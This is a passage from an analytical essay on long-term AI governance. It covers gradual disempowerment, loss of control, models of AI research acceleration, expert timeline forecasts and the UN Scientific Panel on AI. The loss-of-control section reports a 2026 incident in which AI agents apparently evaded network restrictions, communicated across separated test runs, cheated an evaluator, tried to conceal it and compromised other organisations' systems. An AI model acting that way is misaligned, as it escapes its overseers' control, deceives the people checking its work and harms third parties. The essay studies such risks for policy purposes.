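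Suppose 80 junior staff score 2 on a scale of understanding and 20 senior staff score 7, for an average of 3. The average among the remaining staff rises to about 3.7 if AI replaces 40 juniors, but falls to about 2.6 if it replaces 10 seniors. An organisation that cares only about saving labour has no reason to prefer the first option. The model covers only one part of gradual disempowerment, and a higher average helps little if too few people remain to supervise the work.

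Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that automation can hide harm from those in charge for years, but also that judges can still force a correction. The scheme automatically sent welfare recipients debt notices and left them to prove that the debts were wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that this made complaints so difficult that ministers did not learn how much suffering the policy caused until its scale forced a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. That account leaves out a 2019 Federal Court case in which the government conceded that it had raised a debt unlawfully, three years before the Royal Commission began. Robodebt also relied on crude averaging of people's incomes, not advanced AI.

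#### Whether people would simply accept it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most serious objection to the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading all of them make the problem worse, whereas real societies also push back. People form movements, elect new governments, break rules and fight one another, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A widespread belief that AI will soon take every job could cause a political upheaval long before the jobs go, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

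This makes it implausible that most people would lose power smoothly and without opposition, but their resistance might still fail. A general strike is a serious threat while the economy needs workers, but the threat weakens as machines take over more tasks. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow. Resistance would therefore work best early, when there is the least evidence of harm.

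Another objection is that voters can always tax or seize the machines, because ownership depends on laws that the state enforces. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is sceptical, arguing that constitutions such as the American one deliberately limit what voters can do to owners. Free elections have also long coexisted with great inequality of wealth and influence. These are good reasons not to rely on elections alone, but they don't prove that voters are helpless. Democracies have also introduced income taxes, nationalised industries and created welfare states, though they did so when they needed workers.

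Official bodies have tended to describe only parts of this scenario. The Panel warned that a shift of production from labour to capital could cause fiscal problems for countries that tax labour, and its list of possible long-term developments includes AI "deeply embedded as an economic actor". Participants in the IMF's planning exercise expected income tax to shrink if firms automated quickly. These statements concern money, whereas the scenario is mainly about influence. The full scenario, gradual disempowerment, counts as taken seriously because researchers have argued in detail that it could happen.

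A government has several reasons not to act against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials cost less than human ones and do not build up independent power bases or refuse orders on principle. Each step may also improve a service, so a minister never has to decide on a particular day whether to act. And a country that kept people in charge of its army and economy might fall behind one that did not, just as a country that slowed AI development on its own might. This risk of falling behind is the best reason to treat gradual disempowerment as an international problem, although Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

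### Loss of control

The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), examines an incident that took place between May and July that year. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR.

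According to Booth's *Time* report *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the breach. The immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models, chiefly an internal research model, had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intend.

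The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the summer of 2026. The long-term scenario also requires that people cannot undo what the systems have done.

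| Condition | In the 2026 incident | What the long-term scenario would need |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Agents cheated on their tasks and tried to conceal it | Goals that last beyond a single task |
| Capability | Agents compromised parts of two companies' systems | Agents that can keep running without their operators' computers |
| Permissive environment | Basic security practices failed at one developer | Similar weaknesses in many important systems at once |
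| Irreversibility | People stopped the activity | A shutdown that fails, or that costs more than society can bear |

If hospitals, power grids and payment systems came to depend on AI agents, turning the agents off might do more immediate harm than leaving them on, even if none of them resisted. Gradual disempowerment could in this way make a loss of control more likely.

Some experts think that "loss of control" is the wrong description of the incident. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task that someone gave it. The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters for the long-term scenario because a system that cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep seeking power afterwards. The attempts at concealment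 are more troubling, since people can only correct behaviour they notice.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, it focused too much on abstract risks and too little on company liability, which has worked elsewhere. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that talk of rogue agents could give the company a defence.

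They are right that OpenAI chose how to train, test and contain its models, but the two explanations are compatible, and the Panel itself accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected security. The disagreement is about what would happen with better security. Liability gives a company a strong reason to contain its models, but damages cannot repair irreversible harm, and liability cannot provide a reliable method of containment if nobody has one. The Panel found in July that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

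A more hopeful argument is that competing AI systems would restrain one another. If one company's agents attacked a power grid, another company's agents could help defend it. This may well work against a single misbehaving system. It would fail if the systems had similar flaws or cooperated with each other. The agents in the 2026 incident communicated when they were supposed to be separate. But they all belonged to one developer, so the incident is weak evidence of how rival developers' systems would behave towards each other.

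The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It says only that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. The UN Secretary-General has used stronger language, listing "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Concern about loss of control therefore draws on both detailed research and debate between states, including a Security Council discussion in September 2026.

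National institutions responded to the incident. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. All are American, as is the company. Other countries have fewer options. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can strengthen its own defences and take legal action afterwards, but it does not supervise the laboratory that the agent came from.

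The Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, so even the United States has a practical reason to share reports across borders. The countries with leading developers may still hesitate to impose strict limits, since much of the protection would go to people in other countries.

### Safeguards that work against each other

A measure that makes one of these scenarios less likely can make another more likely. The simplest defence against a loss of control is AI that always obeys its operator, but the leader of a coup would want the same obedience. AI that refuses illegal orders would protect better against coups, but it would have to judge for itself what is legal, and its operators would have to accept that it will sometimes disobey them.

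Coup plotters who replace soldiers with AI also remove the people who could have stopped the AI if it turned out to have goals of its own. Their coup could therefore end with them losing control of the AI.

Efforts to keep AI under control can concentrate power, and international institutions would face this conflict on a larger scale. If states merged their most advanced AI work into a single project, they could end the race that tempts developers to neglect safety, but whoever ran the project would have more power than any AI company has now. Spreading powerful models widely would reduce that concentration but leave many more systems to keep under control. Any proposal for a new agency has to explain both how the agency would restrain AI and who could overrule the people running it.

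## Fast and slow transitions and the time institutions would have

Founding a new agency would take years, and researchers disagree about whether governments have that long. In a fast transition, AI would go from matching the best human researchers to far exceeding them within a few years, or even months. In a slow transition, AI might keep improving quickly, but firms, hospitals and ministries would take decades to reorganise around it. The British government has used versions of both in its planning, in scenarios called "Take-Off" and "Slow Burn".

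### How AI research could speed itself up

Developers increasingly use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next model. If the next model is better at this work, it can help developers build its successor sooner. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so each further improvement takes more research. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

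Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all the research on AI, so that research effort rises in step with *A*. Let *a* be the return to research effort and *b* the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a constant *c*:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*a*−*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and *A* grows at a steady percentage rate. When *a* is smaller than *b*, growth slows as *A* rises, though it never stops. Growth accelerates only if *a* exceeds *b*.

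It follows that each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which multiply *A* by about 1,000, go like this:

| *a* − *b* | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When *a* exceeds *b*, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, 7.7 years at 0.2 and 3.4 years at 0.5. Economists call that end point a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit the model leaves out, such as electricity or the time an experiment takes, would have to stop the process first.

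Small differences between *a* and *b* therefore have large effects, and they are hard to measure. Researchers can count staff and computers, but they have to infer how much harder ideas have become to find. The equation also overestimates the speed of progress while people still do part of the research, because their part can delay the rest.

Software research is one of several feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. For instance, better software might help engineers design better chips, which allow more software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of all the loops outweighs the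 diminishing returns to ideas. Software research that would slow down by itself could then keep accelerating because of the other loops.

In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from today.

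Research also may not divide neatly among millions of AI workers. If a training run takes three months, a thousand extra researchers still have to wait for the result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard growth models assume no such limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. In the simple equation, the limit would make *a* fall as *A* grows, so progress could accelerate for a few years and then settle down.

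Automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it alone. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

### Signs that the loop has begun

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

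METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The commercial reason is understandable, but because of the redactions, governments and UN bodies cannot check METR's conclusion from the published text.

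Even an exact figure of two would not show that *a* exceeds *b*. A company might double its pace once by giving every researcher a good coding agent, and then continue at the new rate. To show that progress was self-reinforcing, METR would need to measure the pace several times and find it rising again with later models.

Outsiders may find such measurements harder to get. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at coding and research increasingly for internal use, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Those staff know more about the newest systems but also have a stronger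 incentive to believe in them.

### The case for a few years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They think this could happen even if AI never speeds up its own improvement, developers stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

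The argument depends on how fast the AI workforce could grow. Forethought's summary of its paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, says that AI cognitive work is growing more than twentyfold a year. Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people do. At twentyfold growth, it would do 20% as much after one year, four times as much after two and 80 times as much after three. It hardly matters whether the starting figure is 1% or 0.1%, because the lower figure would delay the outcome by less than a year.

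The weak step in the argument is from research effort to technology. A new drug still needs trials and a new reactor still needs a site, so physical work limits the pace of both, as it limits growth. A century of ideas in a decade is therefore easier to believe than a century of change in how people live. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly about decisions that governments would face in quick succession and could not easily reverse, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. Governments could face some of these decisions well before the ordinary economy had caught up.

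*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fast transition in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they had raised their estimate to 75%.

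METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI was making research progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because research also needs computing power. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

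They tried several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extending what employees report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's figure.

These methods agree partly because most of them use data from the same few months at one company. In August the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November below 4%, and the team has not settled on why it was wrong. Their earlier dates had also moved a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but no treaty could keep up with dates that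 move this often.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society about as fast as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products firms build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would therefore have decades to adjust even if AI methods advanced rapidly.

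Recent tests give this view some support. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, including one in which AI designed new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six leading models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's office and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

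In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, since 33-fold growth takes about five doublings, assuming one every four months. More seriously, the gap has been widening. If that continues, AI might do very well on tests for years before anyone could leave it in charge of a research programme.

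Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI research could speed itself up but doubts that it could go far with fixed computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Patel had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

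The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, also gives later dates. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
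|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters in the survey | AGI as the survey defines it | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
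| Experts in the survey | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The survey's dates for AGI assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, and the typical expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the experts' conditional probabilities yields roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Yet the same experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Either many of them expect a transformation without AGI, which is possible, or they did not check their answers against each other.

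The survey's typical expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress in software, where self-accelerating research would begin, though it doesn't refute a forecast about every occupation.

Overall, the evidence favours the view that AI could soon do most AI research, but that other work will change slowly. Slow change elsewhere is compatible with fast change inside AI laboratories, so 2050 is a poor planning date for an institution concerned with what happens in them.

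### What each side wants institutions to do

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think that companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants a narrower halt, in which companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He wants this because he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, as he says in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on preparing for a wide range of problems, because they think governments could not safely leave all of them to future AI.

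Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, through better defences, incident reporting and regulators with enough technical staff. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted holders, arguing that such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on those few. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause but agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a workable plan and that antagonising China is unwise if a global treaty may be necessary.

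Any country can make its hospitals and power grids more resilient, but a pause would achieve little without the United States and China. An unnecessary pause would postpone medical and economic benefits and might entrench the companies already ahead, while resilience alone might do nothing against a system that people could not stop. Better security at the leading companies and independent assessors free to publish their findings would be worth having on either view, so governments could start on both without deciding who is right about 2027.

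### Thirty-three months

The UN formed its advisory body on AI in October 2023, and the Scientific Panel that grew out of this process published its first report 33 months later, in July 2026. Over 33 months, the length of software tasks that AI can finish would grow about 26 times if it doubled every seven months (2^(33/7)), and about 300 times if it doubled every four months (2^(33/4)).

The doubling time may be shorter than four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on its old set of tasks and 89 days on its new one. At 89 days, growth over 33 months would be about 2,500-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though it could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

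Such multiples do not measure how much more useful or dangerous AI has become. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. AI's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours between March 2024 and February 2026. The rise from 4 to 30 minutes was a factor of 7.5 and comparatively easy. The remaining factor of 24 is better evidence of real progress, and it is still very large for less than two years.

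Past treaties took from a few months to decades. The table below gives the same calculation for four of them, counting from the listed event or first formal step to the treaty's entry into force.

| Process | Start and end | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl disaster, April 1986, to October 1986 | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
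| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Start of talks, December 1986, to January 1989 | 25 | 12 times | 76 times |
| UN advisory body to first Panel report | October 2023 to July 2026 | 33 | 26 times | 300 times |
| UN climate convention | Decision to negotiate, December 1990, to March 1994 | 39 | 48 times | 860 times |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965, to March 1970 | 55 | 230 times | 14,000 times |

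The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took almost 21 years from its opening conference in 1973 to enter into force, which is too long for the calculation to be meaningful. Counting from the start of negotiations also makes the quicker treaties look faster than they were. Scientists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and states had agreed on a framework convention in 1985, before talks on the Montreal Protocol began. The accident convention was quick because the disaster had just happened and its main duty, to warn other countries, was easy for governments to accept. A treaty limiting the most valuable technology in the world would require much more of them.

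If Lifland and colleagues are right, the crucial year ends thirteen months from now, before a second process like the UN's could be half finished. Erdil's median date would leave time for nearly five consecutive processes of that length. But the date of full automation is the wrong deadline for many dangers. Wages and tax revenue change only as firms adopt AI, which gives finance ministries time to watch and respond. An AI agent could break out of a test, or a small group could take control of a company's best model, without any such adoption.

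Most of the 33 months went into creating the Panel, which then worked much faster. It published its brief on the OpenAI incident in September 2026, about two months after the events ended. Even if task length doubled every four months, it would have grown only 1.4-fold in that time. A brief is not binding, and states are slower to grant the powers that inspectors or regulators would need. But the delay that governments can most easily shorten is the one before an institution exists. They can do this by founding it before they agree on how urgently they need it.

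## How the UN Scientific Panel assesses AI

Governments founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without agreeing on how urgently they needed it. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended the panel in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to Minkara (2026), the advisory body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions lacked a common factual basis. The same month the report came out, world leaders promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a panel, and diplomats then spent most of a year negotiating what it could do.

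### From a recommendation to forty members

Early plans gave the Panel a larger role in looking ahead. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which gathered ideas from consultations with member states, included "horizon scanning", a systematic search for early signs of change, and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. By June, a draft from the United Nations (2025) had the Panel "synthesizing and analyzing existing research", and the final text included neither the scanning nor the warnings. The February paper was not a draft resolution, so it doesn't show who objected to these tasks, if anyone did. Their removal matters because a panel that only synthesises research can't look further ahead than that research does.

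The General Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. On 12 February 2026, however, the Assembly voted at the United States' request on the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed as members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

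### How the Panel works

The UN General Assembly set the rules for the Panel's membership in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve three-year terms, which currently run until 11 February 2029, and do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep their disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country, at present Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

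The limit of two members per nationality means that the Panel draws on many countries but does not reflect where the AI industry is concentrated. The United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the Panel, although their institutions produced 88% of the notable AI models of 2025.

Bengio explained the panel's working methods to the Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members divided into seven working groups, covering AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. No member could veto the majority view, but at the end each could either sign off on the whole text or have a disagreement recorded in it, and no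 one recorded a disagreement.

Ressa told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That may be right, but a consensus report can also leave out the views of members who think the dangers are overstated, so some of what the Panel omitted may have been less alarming than what it kept.

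The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add short thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked what concrete recommendations to expect, while India urged the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

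In practice, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sometimes comes close to making recommendations. It called a UN-based forum for AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and thought the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI might help poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but both would enlarge the role of the UN, which houses the Panel.

### What the mandate leaves out

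Resolution 79/325 restricts the Panel to non-military matters. The Panel interprets this as also excluding military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology, so it can assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so. This is a serious gap in assessing how AI may change society in the long term, because military rivalry may drive much of that change.

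The resolution also gives the Panel no right to demand information from companies or governments. It provides for staff support "within existing resources" and encourages donors to contribute, on condition that the contributions become public.

### What the July 2026 report concludes

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, four months after the members first met. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Tests quickly become outdated, the companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, and institutions built to oversee software controlled by people do not suit agents that act alone. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but there is little evidence on whether they work.

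The Panel was more positive about AI built for a particular task, such as screening for disease or warning of crop failure. These systems bring measurable benefits where trained people and follow-up services are already in place, and regulators find them easier to govern than general-purpose AI.

Some of the findings bear on long-term change even though the studies were short. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48% compared with working without AI, and a tutoring version that gave hints and guided pupils through the steps improved it by 127%. But pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, a harm that the tutoring version reduced. One experiment in school mathematics can't show that the same would happen to adults in their jobs, but if it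 did, a workforce could look more productive while losing the skill to check the AI's work.

Other findings are that extra training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive and that false claims were as convincing as true ones. Developers can also train small open models to be as persuasive as the leading ones, so controlling a few large companies would not be enough to contain the problem.

The Panel acknowledged that researchers do not know whether productivity gains in single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy, how AI will affect overall employment, or how small effects on individuals accumulate into effects on a society. Most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, but two-thirds of the world's workers work outside these settings.

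### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they make costly decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late for those decisions to work. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma and credits the idea to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A small calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *H* the harm it would prevent, *p* the chance that the danger is real and *q* the chance that proof arrives in time to act. Acting now costs *C*. A government that waits pays for the precaution only if the danger proves real in time, and suffers the harm if the proof comes too late, so on average waiting costs:

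*p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *H*]

Suppose the precaution costs $5 billion, the harm would cost $100 billion and the danger has a 10% chance of being real. Waiting costs $0.5 billion on average if proof is certain to arrive in time and $10 billion if it is certain to arrive late. Waiting is cheaper than acting now only if *q*, the chance that proof arrives in time, is above about 53%. If the harm would cost $1,000 billion, *q* has to be above 95%.

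The calculation assumes that the precaution works completely and costs the same later, and for most AI risks nobody knows *p* or *q*. It still explains Bengio's advice to the Assembly that governments should let the size of the stakes guide them when evidence is missing. They can err by guarding against dangers that would never have arisen or by ignoring real ones for lack of proof, and the second mistake can do much more harm.

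Better measurement raises *q*. The Panel described several ways to improve measurement, including tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release through incident reports and usage data. It judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". That seems fair for dangerous abilities, since a well-equipped team can test a model in weeks, but even test results go out of date. The Panel cited a result in which AI agents beat human researchers on research tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks, and warned that AI had already improved since then.

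The judgement is too optimistic when applied to slow social change. To learn whether people who studied with AI become worse engineers or less independent-minded voters, researchers would have to follow them for ten or twenty years. By then nearly everyone might have studied with AI, leaving almost nobody to compare them with.

### Almost nothing after 2030

The Panel covers the "long-term" future of AI in a single bullet point, which lists self-improving agents, exponential acceleration of the technology, AI as an economic actor, and convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology. It does not say how these developments would affect wages, governments or relations between states. The short and medium terms also get one bullet point each, and none of the three includes dates.

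In its economic passages, the Panel cites forecasts that cover ten years at most and gives no date for the full-automation scenario. Karger and colleagues asked economists about both 2030 and 2050, but the Panel cited only the answers for 2030.

The bullet points also describe only one future, in which AI keeps advancing, and mention shortages of energy and data only as obstacles. When Poland and Latvia asked in June which risks people underrate, Bengio named the failure to consider different scenarios for the technology itself. Bengio said that progress could stop or continue at its current rate and that countries should ideally prepare for all the possibilities, but the report gives them little help in doing so.

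The report's shortcomings are understandable, since the panel's members had about three months to produce it and called it preliminary. The first full report, due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the panel's work.

### Two other ways to assess a science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest in subject to the UN Panel's report, but it comes from outside the UN. The British government has sponsored these reports since hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

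| | UN Panel | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Climate change | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | Several hundred scientists for each full assessment | More than 100 independent experts |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members and hear briefings, but do not approve the text | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Over 30 countries nominate advisers |
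| Pace | Yearly, with briefs in between | Six to seven years for a full assessment | Roughly yearly |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken a summary, but a government that has accepted every sentence finds it hard to dispute the facts later in a negotiation. Governments make no such commitment to the UN Panel's findings, but its members can quickly publish conclusions that governments dislike. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the choice as a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some link to the Panel's administration and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

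The Panel's faster process is probably better for AI than the IPCC's. An IPCC-style assessment begun in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, might be appearing only now. But the Panel's work is checked less thoroughly, especially the thematic briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a narrower subject than the UN Panel's first report, but more thoroughly. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, while the Panel's report has fewer than 60 pages and 386 references. Neither makes specific policy recommendations. The Safety Report explores alternative futures in more depth, using the OECD's four scenarios for 2030. The Panel's report covers much that the Safety Report does not, such as AI in agriculture and the thousands of languages that today's models handle poorly.

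The UN Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including those about the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current safety testing. Bengio also leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so the same warning from both should not count as two independent opinions.

### How serious the criticisms are

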